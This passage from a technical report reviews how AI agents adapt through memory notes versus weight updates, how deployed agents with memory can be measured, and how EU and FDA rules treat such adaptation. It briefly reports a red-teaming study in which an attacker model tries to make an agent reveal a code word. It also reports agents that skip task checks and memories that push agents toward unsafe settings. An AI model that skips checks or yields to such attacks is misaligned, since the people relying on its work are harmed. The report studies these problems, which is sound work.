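Other versions used either reinforcement learning or self-distillation to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. Reinforcement learning made the agent's actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above the average of its group of 16, and less likely if it scored below. Self-distillation gave a copy of the model a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one, and trained the agent towards the choices the copy would make with that information.

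These are the success rates in per cent, with standard errors for the mean. The rows with context use the successful-attempts version.

| What changed | Software | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 ± 0.4 |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 ± 0.3 |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 ± 0.7 |
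| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 ± 1.0 |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 ± 1.6 |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 ± 1.3 |

Context alone added 20.6 points, two and a half times as much as reinforcement learning alone. Combining them added only 2.2 points more than context alone. This extra gain ranged from −0.6 to 6.7 points across the five task orders, so it may be due to chance.

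Reinforcement learning raised the average under all four ways of choosing what to keep in context, which strengthens the case for combining the two. The largest average gain, 6.3 points, came when the agent kept failed attempts as well as successes, and this version improved in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. But it still reached only 49.8%, about the same as the agent that kept only successes and had no training, so choosing better examples helped about as much as updating the weights.

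Training alone did as well as context alone in only one of the four environments, database repairs, which also had the longest series, with 44 tasks. Training might also do as well as context in other long series, when old attempts no longer fit in the context, but four environments are too few to establish that.

### Skipped checks

The agents with context took fewer steps, largely because they no longer had to rediscover how each environment worked. For example, they seldom looked up the apps' documentation. But they also skipped checks that depended on the current task. On database repairs, they increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries.

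In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people and request the other three shares. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe an attempt in which the agent with context alone requested $31.25 from each roommate. That is a quarter of $125, perhaps a figure left over from an earlier bill. The agent that also had reinforcement learning worked out $29.75, read the requests back and then submitted. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for the agent with context alone. A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake if it applied what it remembers about last week's cushions to a new refund.

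Across the four environments, adding reinforcement learning partly restored these checks while keeping routine lookups low. This makes sense because the reward depends on the current task, so an attempt that copies an old answer gets no reward. Self-distillation didn't consistently have this effect. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that it may teach the agent to skip the checks because the copy with hindsight already has information about what worked.

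The paper does not claim that the extra checks caused the higher scores. In another database task, agents with context and reinforcement learning ran a query every time but succeeded in two of 16 attempts, while agents with context and self-distillation never ran one and succeeded six times.

The researchers also tested finished agents with either the memory or the adapter removed, a real version of the test in which the shop deletes the refund agent's store. One agent solved 43.8% of the software repairs with both, 32.1% with only its adapter, and 23.6% with its memory but the original weights. The training had clearly left something in the weights. On the app tasks, however, adapters without their memories did worse than the untrained model. The agents had already practised on all these tasks, so the adapter may hold answers to particular repairs rather than skill at repairing.

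All these results depend on attempting each task 16 times from the same starting point, which most deployed agents can't do. A shop, for example, can't restart the same customer's visit 16 times. This form of reinforcement learning needs a group of attempts to compare, whereas replay needs only one good attempt.

### When weight updates win

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, trained an agent without repeated attempts from the same starting point and got nearly the opposite result. Their agent, built on Qwen3-8B, had to obey several rules in its instructions, such as never revealing a code word. A second model tried to make it break a rule, with up to three attempts per scenario and feedback after each one. The agent met 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 while training ran in the background. The table gives the share of attacks it resisted, averaged over nine runs:

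| Method | Groups it had not yet met | All groups, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% |
| Feedback in context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The middle column is better evidence of learning, because the final scores include scenarios that the agent had trained on. Even in the middle column, self-distillation more than doubled the score of the agent with context.

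However, the context in this study was poor. It held up to 20,000 tokens of the attackers' earlier messages and the feedback on them, but not the agent's own replies, so the agent could read about past successes without seeing a reply that had worked. In contrast, Mirtaheri and colleagues' best agent had a context full of complete successes. Fallah and colleagues have shown that training works better than a list of past attacks. This is a much weaker claim than that training works better than context in general.

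Better examples might still not have been enough, because the agent already had every rule in its instructions but had trouble obeying them under pressure. Coding agents in the TellOnce experiments had a similar problem with users' preferences. Training can change how readily a model follows an instruction it already has.

### Tasks that change in stages

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on tasks that changed in stages, mostly using Qwen3-8B. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the agent's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best. When the tasks moved from tool use to financial calculations to biology, GEPA improved quickly on finance, then lost nearly all the gain during the biology stage. Agentic Context Engineering, the growing list of lessons described earlier, also improved and then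 declined. Only a form of self-distillation, in which the model from the previous stage acts as the teacher, finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

Prompt methods also did worse over time when agents had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. After training on reports from earlier years, agents with rewritten prompts did worse on reports from later years, while self-distillation's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because few future years remained by then and each had only 50 test reports. On a single year, 62% would mean 31 right answers, compared with 25 from guessing.

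The study's results on changing facts are less settled. Its main test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, along with others that had stayed the same. Self-distillation appeared to seriously damage the model's existing knowledge, lowering its score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. But many of the "changes" were only formatting edits. In a cleaned-up version of the test, self-distillation no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the new ones either. Reinforcement learning did somewhat better, ending with a score of about 0.22 on changed facts without losing the unchanged ones.

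### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the agents had to learn. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents stayed in one environment and needed to know how it worked, which past attempts show well. Fallah and colleagues' agent needed to obey more consistently. In the staged tests, GEPA had one set of instructions for subjects with little in common, so improving them for biology could make them worse for finance. A harness that saved the finance instructions and reloaded them for finance questions would avoid some of this loss, if it could identify the subject.

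The feedback also differed. Reinforcement learning did well when a program could check the result exactly, and badly on share prices, where a sound prediction often turns out wrong. Self-distillation depends on what the feedback contains. In *CLaaS*, the feedback after a failure included a reminder that system instructions take "absolute priority" over user requests, which is nearly the whole lesson and much more informative than a count of failed software tests.

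Model size can't explain why these studies disagree, since the main comparisons all used models with 8 or 9 billion weights, but this also makes them limited evidence about larger models. In Harrington and colleagues' test of linked email tasks, the untrained 8-billion-weight model failed every chain of more than one step. After training on examples from a stronger agent, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains. A 32-billion-weight model completed 32.4% of the three-step chains with no training, and 46.5% with a list of lessons in its context. A stronger model can often make better use of a note, which raises ᾱ and leaves less for training to add. Nobody has yet run a comparison like Mirtaheri and colleagues' on the strongest models of late 2026.

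### Training in the middle of a task

Test-time training updates a model's weights on material it encounters during use, sometimes within a single task. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) applied it to agents that lose their way in long tasks, for example by revisiting places they have already searched. Their system keeps training the model on the text of the task so far.

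This creates its own feedback loop. The updated model writes the text that the next update uses, so an agent that is stuck trains on its own repetition and gets more stuck. To counter this, Wang and colleagues give less weight to phrases that appeared in earlier updates and full weight to new ones. With this weighting, success rates rose by up to 5.0 percentage points on the household tasks of ALFWorld and 4.9 on a set of software repairs, while the system cost up to 1.9 times as much to run. The gains came mostly where the model could already do the work but drifted off course, so the method seems to help an agent keep its existing abilities more than it teaches new ones.

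### Moving lessons from notes into weights

Consolidating an agent's notes into its weights, as Xu and colleagues propose, raises the question of what text to train on.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) lets a model write its own training material. The model lists the implications of a passage, and the system trains an adapter on the list. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones. Accuracy rose from 33.5% with training on the passage itself to 47.0% with training on the model's own material. But testing each list took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required training and evaluating a new version of the model. Performance on earlier passages also declined as the updates accumulated.

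O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this decline with invented facts. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained 20 such facts into a small Qwen3 model one after another, then asked it about the first 19. Some questions asked for the fact itself, and others required using it, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

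When each update repeated the same statement, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When each used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. Under more lenient marking, the original model got 91% right with the relevant fact in its prompt and 4% without it. If a search found the right fact only 60% of the time, as it did for the refund agent, the original model would be right about 56% of the time (0.6 × 91 + 0.4 × 4). For storing a list of facts, an external memory with mediocre search would therefore probably work better than the best training method in this study.

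How well the model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later facts. After they taught it ten more facts by repetition, it could answer 8% to 9% of questions about the original one, compared with 44% to 48% when they used varied examples for the later facts. Varying the examples for the original fact made no clear difference. A shop could therefore train the model carefully on the bundle rule on Monday and lose that rule by teaching it about gift cards through repetition later in the week.

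Facts that the model could no longer use had not always vanished. In 54 cases where repetition had left the model failing every question about a fact, it still retained a median of 69% of the original increase in the probability it gave to the statement. A test of how well the model predicts text could therefore suggest that it remembers a fact when it can't answer a single question about it. This supports the argument of *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) that anyone claiming memory for test-time training should test what the model does, and compare it with a system that stores the same information explicitly. (Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.)

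A more promising use of training may be to leave the facts in the notes and teach the model to use them. Engram, a company that works on agent memory, tested this in *Learning in a world of notes* (2026). It gave agents a fixed set of notes, written by another agent, and used reinforcement learning to train them on tasks in the same collection of files. On separate test tasks, the trained agents were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same agents with the same notes but no training. They kept an advantage after edits to the notes totalling 23 million tokens, so they had probably learned something about reading notes and not just the notes' contents. Engram has a commercial interest in the result, but the result fits Mirtaheri and colleagues' finding that training can correct bad habits in how agents use stored experience.

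*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and Agrawal, 2026) divides the work in a similar way but lets both parts change. The system keeps improving a prompt that holds the details of the task, while reinforcement learning changes the weights more slowly. On reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the training data that reinforcement learning alone required. The weights also stayed closer to those of the original model, and the trained model was better at learning the next task. If the prompt holds the details, training has less to store in the weights and is less likely to overwrite old abilities.

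### The costs of an online update

The computation needed for an update varies a good deal. In *CLaaS*, a training step took 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario took 30 to 60, so training didn't slow the agent down, but it occupied a second high-end processor. In Engram, training took 5% to 30% as much computation as building the notes. Using context also takes computation each time, and Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents could carry about 76,000 tokens of history into every attempt.

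Getting the settings right may be a greater obstacle. Fallah and colleagues reuse each experience for several updates, because real scenarios come up only once. When they raised the limit from one update to 25, the final score of one reinforcement-learning method rose from 31.2% to 43.9%. At 50, that method's training collapsed, while self-distillation was still improving. Too high a learning rate also ruined the agent within one or two groups of scenarios. The researchers found good settings through trial runs on the same kind of task, but an agent learning from live customers has no trial runs.

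Each update produces a new model, which someone has to check. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), in which a model edits its weights directly by writing code, uses paired tests for this. The edited model and the original answer the same problems with the same random seeds, so differences in the questions can't explain a change in the score. Paired testing is a sensible minimum for any update, but it detects only damage that the test problems cover.

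Mistakes are also harder to undo. Suppose the supervisor typed $35 instead of $30 on Monday and nobody noticed for a month. If the lesson is in a note, the shop can delete it along with anything the agent concluded from it. If the shop has trained the model every night, it has to restore the weights from before Monday, remove the bad example and repeat a month of training. The result is another model, which also needs testing.

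Xu and colleagues therefore propose recording where each training example came from, saving every version of the weights, and blocking any update that makes the agent worse on earlier tests. They would also give each user or team a separate adapter, so that an operator could switch one off without affecting the others. They recommend that the agent keep working from its notes until an update has passed such checks.

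## Measuring adaptation in agents already in use

Training an agent's weights produces a new model that someone can test before release. A note saved while the agent is in use also changes the agent, but the product keeps the same name and version number.

### What a test result describes

Suppose two branches of the shop install the same refund agent on the same day. Three months later, the agent's memory at one branch holds the rule "refund the item's share of the price paid", while at the other it holds the mistaken rule "refund half the price paid". When a customer returns one of three cushions from a $90 set, the first agent proposes $30 and the second $45. A report that identifies the agent only by model and version would not distinguish between them.

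Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, showed that copies of one model can make quite different decisions when they hold different memories. They gave eight models 105 invented professional tasks, each with a few critical settings that affect safety or quality. Every model did each task with no memories, with neutral memories of the user's private life, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience. In one task, the user's habit of skimming novels led the agent to choose "quick" over "comprehensive" checks before a large update to a product catalogue. Neutral memories changed 5% to 12% of the critical settings for the worse, depending on the model, while memories that showed a trait changed 38% to 83%. These are worst cases, because the researchers had refined the tasks to produce as large an effect as possible.

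Most tests reset the agent between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a designer can then judge safety one task at a time, because nothing from the past can affect the next decision. That reasoning fails once the agent keeps a memory store between tasks. A test that starts with an empty store measures the agent as it is on its first day, and the result may be a poor guide to how the same agent behaves six months later.

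### What to copy

To test the agent as it is now, an operator needs a snapshot, a copy of everything that can affect its behaviour and not just its notes. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) divides the persistent part of an agent into its identity, its private memory, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The language model, harness and host computer that run this part can each change separately, so the snapshot has to record their versions too. If the harness trains a small network to choose which notes to retrieve, the snapshot must also include that network's weights.

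Besides memory, the always-on agents that Anthropic describes have state that is easy to overlook: timers, permissions and an inbox of waiting events. A timer set on Monday to follow up on a missing parcel can change what the agent does on Friday, even if its notes haven't changed.

Copying the files may be simple. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, one of the harnesses compared earlier, keeps its memory as plain text files. The study also found that memory carried over unreliably between sessions, so finding a rule in the files doesn't prove that the agent uses it.

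Documents outside the store, such as the shop's policy page, are harder to copy because other people edit them. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution. LinkedIn's customer-support agent searches a dated snapshot of the company's help articles. Each refresh creates a new snapshot and keeps the old one, so an engineer can repeat a search on the articles as they were when the agent ran it.

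### A measurement design

With snapshots available, the shop could measure its agent like this:

1. Copy the whole agent system on a regular schedule, and again before any planned change.
2. Run a fixed set of probe tasks from the copy. These are old requests whose right answers the shop knows. Use a simulated payment tool, and restore the copy after every task so that the agent can't learn the answers.
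3. Run the same probes from an empty store, and from a store of equal length filled with irrelevant notes.
4. If the results differ, remove, swap or restore parts of the store and run the probes again to find the cause.
5. On live work, record the agent's proposal for each new request before the right answer can reach its memory.
6. Track cost, human interventions and safety along with accuracy.

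The simulated payment tool matters because an agent restored from a saved state has no record of what it did after that state was saved. Ding and colleagues describe how such an agent may write a slightly different version of a request it has already sent. An outside service may treat this version as new, and the shop could pay the same refund twice.

The irrelevant notes, like Dabas and colleagues' neutral memories, control for the effect of longer text. Each probe also needs several runs. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw did not behave identically each time, even when every controllable variable was fixed.

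How often to run the probes depends on how quickly the agent can change. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on their own output became less safe gradually, whereas their customer-service agent with memory collapsed between two checks ten rounds apart. A shop that handles hundreds of requests a day and runs its probes monthly could miss such a change for weeks.

Fixed probes also go out of date as the shop's products and policies change. New requests stay current, but they give a fair score only if the agent answers before it is told the right amount. If it proposes $12 for the mug, hears that the right amount is $9 and then proposes $9, that request should count as a failure. On a random sample of requests, the shop could also run a copy of the agent with an empty memory store in the background, without letting it act. The supervisor should work out the refund for each of these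 requests before seeing either proposal. The difference between the two scores measures how much the agent's memory helps with current requests.

An agent's accuracy can improve while other results get worse. Lorica recommends also tracking cost and how often a person has to step in. For example, a memory store might make the refund agent's refunds more accurate but also lead it to propose refunds for 7% of improper claims, up from 2%. The shop would notice this increase only if its probes included claims the agent should refuse.

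### Finding the responsible notes

In the following invented results, the shop runs 100 probes about items from sets, five times each, on the agent as it stands in September:

| What the store contains | Right refunds |
|---|---|
| Everything | 80% |
| Nothing | 56% |
| Irrelevant notes of the same length | 55% |
| Everything except the rule about sets | 63% |
| Only the rule about sets | 78% |
| August's snapshot | 79% |

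The store adds 24 percentage points, and the irrelevant notes show that its length isn't the reason. The rule about sets adds 22 points by itself, but deleting it from the full store lowers the score by only 17, because the agent can partly compensate with old cases. Removal tests can therefore understate a note's effect. If the store held two copies of the rule, deleting either one might change nothing. The differences between 78%, 79% and 80% are so small that they could be noise.

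Swapping stores between the two branches would test whether the difference in their refunds comes from the stores or from something else, such as their supervisors. Dabas and colleagues ran a similar test by moving each set of biased memories to a different task that shared none of its key words. The effect remained at 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4, so overlapping words explained only part of it.

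Old snapshots can also show when a fault began. If the shop has 26 weekly copies and the fault has persisted since it first appeared, testing the middle copy shows which half to search next. Repeating this finds the week in about five rounds of tests. Few systems make this possible. Of the 435 works on persistent agents that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only 27 provided any way to roll back the agent's state.

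Restoring one part of an agent may not restore its behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini a file describing it as careful, then replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent built up memories from a user who rewarded speed, and Tallam then restored the original file. Another model scored how decisive and free of caveats the answers were:

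| Description | Memories | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

Restoring the file removed only 1.6 points of the 5-point change, so 68% remained. The test used just five tasks, and the agent may have been right to remember that its user liked quick answers. But the result shows why an operator should check what an agent does after a rollback instead of assuming that the rollback worked. It also shows that the effects of separate causes don't simply add up. The new description alone raised the score by 5 points, and the memories raised it by 3.4 with the careful description, but the new description and the memories together raised it by only 5.

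All these tests take place after the fact, whereas *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to estimate, while the agent is working, how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour. The paper argues that a memory's text isn't enough to tell whether it caused the change. For example, the note "refund half the price paid" is harmless when the set is a pair of mugs, but may not be when the set is larger.

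### Five reasons for a better score

The score of an agent in use may change for reasons other than the notes it keeps. The usual way to separate these causes is to change one factor at a time. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) does this with thirteen agents on a social network, changing only the personality file in one experiment, only the model in another and only the operating rules in a third.

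The shop can do the same with its own history. Suppose the agent proposed the right refund for 88.5% of returns in March, when its store was empty, and for 91.7% in September. Over those six months the shop changed the model and the harness, the store grew, and customers learned to mention that an item came from a set. Sets also rose from 10% to 30% of returns. The agent gets 95% of ordinary returns right throughout. The shop starts with the March system and makes one change at a time, using invented figures again:

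| Change | Right on sets | Right on all returns | Effect on all returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (March) | 30% | 88.5% | – |
| New model | 50% | 90.5% | +2.0 |
| New harness | 56% | 91.1% | +0.6 |
| September's store | 80% | 93.5% | +2.4 |
| September's customers | 84% | 93.9% | +0.4 |
| September's mix of tasks | 84% | 91.7% | −2.2 |

For the fifth row, the shop reruns the probes with the wording customers now use for the same kinds of return. The last row needs no new runs because it only gives more weight to sets, which are harder: 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 84% = 91.7%.

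Changes to the agent itself added 5.0 points, but the live score rose by only 3.2 because the work became harder. The store's share was 2.4 points, partly because sets were rare in March. At September's mix, the same 24-point improvement on sets would add 7.2 points overall.

These shares depend on the order of the changes. With the original harness, the old model got 30% of set returns right without notes and 66% with them, while the new one got 50% and 74%. If the shop changes the model first, it credits 20 points to the model and 24 to the store. If it adds the store first, it credits 36 points to the store and 8 to the model. The results differ because notes help a better model less, and neither order is wrong. The shop can report both results or average them, which gives 30 points for the store and 14 for the model.

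The shop also has to make the comparison while it still has access to both models, because nobody can run the old combinations once the provider withdraws the old model.

### Influence is not improvement

A score shows whether an agent improved, but not how strongly its experience affects what it does. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of that effect, called plasticity, and defines it as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. So far, this report has used "plasticity" to mean how well an agent takes in new information. The paper's definition differs because it includes no reward, right answer or goal.

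Take the observations O in a period from a to b and the actions A in a period from c to d. For an agent λ and a set of possible environments E, the definition is

plasticity(λ, E) = max over e in E of I(O_a:b → A_c:d)

The quantity I is called the generalised directed information:

I(O_a:b → A_c:d) = Σ I(O_a:min(b,i) ; A_i | O_1:a−1, A_1:i−1)

where the sum runs over the action times i from max(a, c) to d. Each term measures how much the observations in the chosen period reduce uncertainty about the action at time i, for someone who already knows all the earlier actions and everything the agent observed before that period. Conditioning on this history keeps the measure from crediting Tuesday's observation with an effect that really began on Monday.

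Suppose that on Monday the supervisor gives the agent one of two rules, with equal probability: refund the share of the price paid, or refund the list price. On Tuesday the right amount for the mug is $9 under the first rule and $12 under the second. An obedient agent proposes the amount that matches the rule 90% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which rule the agent heard has 1 bit of uncertainty about its proposal, because both amounts are equally likely. Someone who knows the rule has about 0.47 bits. The influence of Monday's observation is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

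A contrary agent that proposes the amount matching the other rule 90% of the time also has an influence of 0.53 bits, even though the obedient agent is right nine times as often. An agent that learns bad habits from misleading feedback can be as plastic as one that learns good habits.

Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is zero for an agent whose actions don't depend on what it observes, such as one that always proposes the list price. It is also zero in any environment whose responses are completely determined by earlier events. If the supervisor could only have given one correction, an observer would learn nothing new from seeing it. To estimate plasticity, the shop therefore has to give copies of the agent different corrections and see whether their later proposals differ, rather than replay Monday's log.

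A variant of the measure uses the agent's internal state instead of its actions. This addresses Lövdén and colleagues' objection to purely behavioural definitions, because the variant would detect the rule as soon as the agent saved it.

The "mirror" in the title refers to the paper's proof that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, or influence over the agent. An agent's own empowerment is its influence over what it observes. Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't have maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment over the same periods. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) builds on these definitions. In the shop, the environment includes dishonest customers as well as the supervisor, so an agent that changes readily in response to anything it reads gives all of them more power over its refunds.

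### Evidence from agents in use

There is little public evidence about how deployed agents change over time. The best studies come from companies reporting on their own systems, and neither of the two strongest follows an agent with fixed weights for months alongside a copy without memory.

LinkedIn's study has the better experimental design. For two weeks, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned users to the original support agent or to a new system that decides when to search for information and whose prompts evolve. Neither system involved fine-tuning. The optimisation process, which the company typically runs once a week, generates candidate prompts, scores them, combines and alters the best ones, and releases the results only after tests on old cases. The share of product questions that the agent handled without passing the user to a person rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the share for cancellations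 rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. With tens of thousands of conversations in each comparison, chance can't explain these gains.

But the experiment compares two designs rather than one agent over time. The new system used a different search method and a different prompt, and the study didn't separate their effects. Two weeks allow only about two rounds of optimisation, and the paper reports one average for the whole period, so we can't tell whether the agent kept improving. The largest gain, from 38.2% to 68.8% of requests sent to the right team, came from a fixed set of 356 labelled cases.

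LinkedIn's agent keeps only short-term context for the current task, so that its memory doesn't grow without control. Longer-lived knowledge has to pass an evaluation and enter a numbered version of the prompts or documents, which lets engineers restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. This makes the agent easier to measure, but a correction can't help the next customer until the company approves a new version.

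The food-delivery service Keeta has followed a customer-service agent for longer. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report on six versions that handled complaints, refunds and cancellations in seven regions between July and October 2026. While each version was in use, GPT-5.4 served other customers at the same time. This gives the comparison some protection against changes in customers and in the mix of complaints. The last column gives the difference in the share of ratings with four or five stars out of five:

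| Version | Correct in simulation | Simulated conversations with a confirmed fault | Satisfaction against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |

By the end, the agent had about caught up with GPT-5.4 in customer satisfaction. Its small leads in the last two periods could be chance. The table also shows why a fixed test can't replace live measurement. From V0 to V1, confirmed faults on the 559 simulated cases fell by a third, yet the satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 widened.

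Keeta retrained the agent's weights between versions, so its results don't show that frozen agents learn. The training cases came from the agent's own failures, but a separate frontier model found and diagnosed them, and a person approved each release. Engineers also changed the harness during this process. Jiang and colleagues say these changes don't affect the comparison because both models received them at the same time, but a change could still have helped one model more than the other.

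Their method for finding the causes of failures is also useful for agents with frozen weights. After confirming a failure, the system checks whether the cause was the model, the written policy or prompt, the tools or harness, the judge, or the computing infrastructure. Where possible, it replays the case while changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If it can't isolate a cause, it reports that. Only failures attributed to the model become training examples, so that the model isn't trained to work around a broken tool.

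Some of the more alarming figures about long-running agents, a 42% fall in task success and 3.2 times as much human intervention, are projections from a simulation in *Agent Drift* (2026), not field data. Ding and colleagues found no study of recovery from corrupted memory that had followed a production system over time.

### What the law counts as adaptation

Regulators also have to decide when a system that changes in use is still the one they assessed. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", without mentioning weights. The Act's introductory text describes adaptiveness as self-learning capabilities that allow the system to change while in use.

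The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system say that an adapted system may give different results from before for the same inputs. They also point out that the definition says only that a system "may" adapt, so a system can count as AI without adapting at all. The refund agent would therefore be an AI system under the Act whether or not its notes count as learning. The guidelines aren't binding, and they don't discuss an agent that keeps notes while its model stays fixed.

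The question matters more for systems that the Act calls high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness. If these systems "continue to learn" after they go on the market, Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. An agent that saves its own decisions and retrieves them as examples fits this description closely. If a hiring agent wrongly rejected an applicant and stored the case as a success, that output would become an input for the next decision.

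The Act doesn't expressly settle whether an agent's notes count under the rule, but the better reading is that they do when the agent writes them from experience and they change how it handles later cases. The Act regulates AI systems, and the store that holds the notes is part of the system. The Act's explanation of adaptiveness also refers to change in use, not to training. Both points weigh against a provider who borrows Xu and colleagues' argument to say that the rule doesn't apply because the model never learns.

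Not every saved item is an adaptation. Saving a customer's new address changes what the agent does for that customer, just as adding a row to an ordinary database would. A note on how to divide the price of a set changes how the agent treats every customer. Probe tasks can help distinguish adaptations from ordinary records by showing whether a new record changes decisions about unrelated people.

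Under the Act, a provider may need a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could describe the kinds of notes an agent may save and how far its performance may change, but it can't list the notes in advance. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A shop's refund agent would not normally be high-risk.

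The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes to medical software. Its 2019 discussion paper defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An agent with fixed weights and a growing store of notes isn't locked in this sense, because a new note can change its answer to the same request.

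Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Under the FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another.

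The guidance is mainly about retrained models and doesn't specify whether an agent's notes count as changes to the device. For many devices, though, a change requires a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a note could do that as easily as new weights. The FDA expects planned changes to be specific enough to test, but a hospital's agent might write hundreds of notes a week, too many for anyone to validate one by one. A workable plan would probably have to keep each batch of new notes out of use until it had passed a fixed set of probes, much as LinkedIn holds back new prompts.
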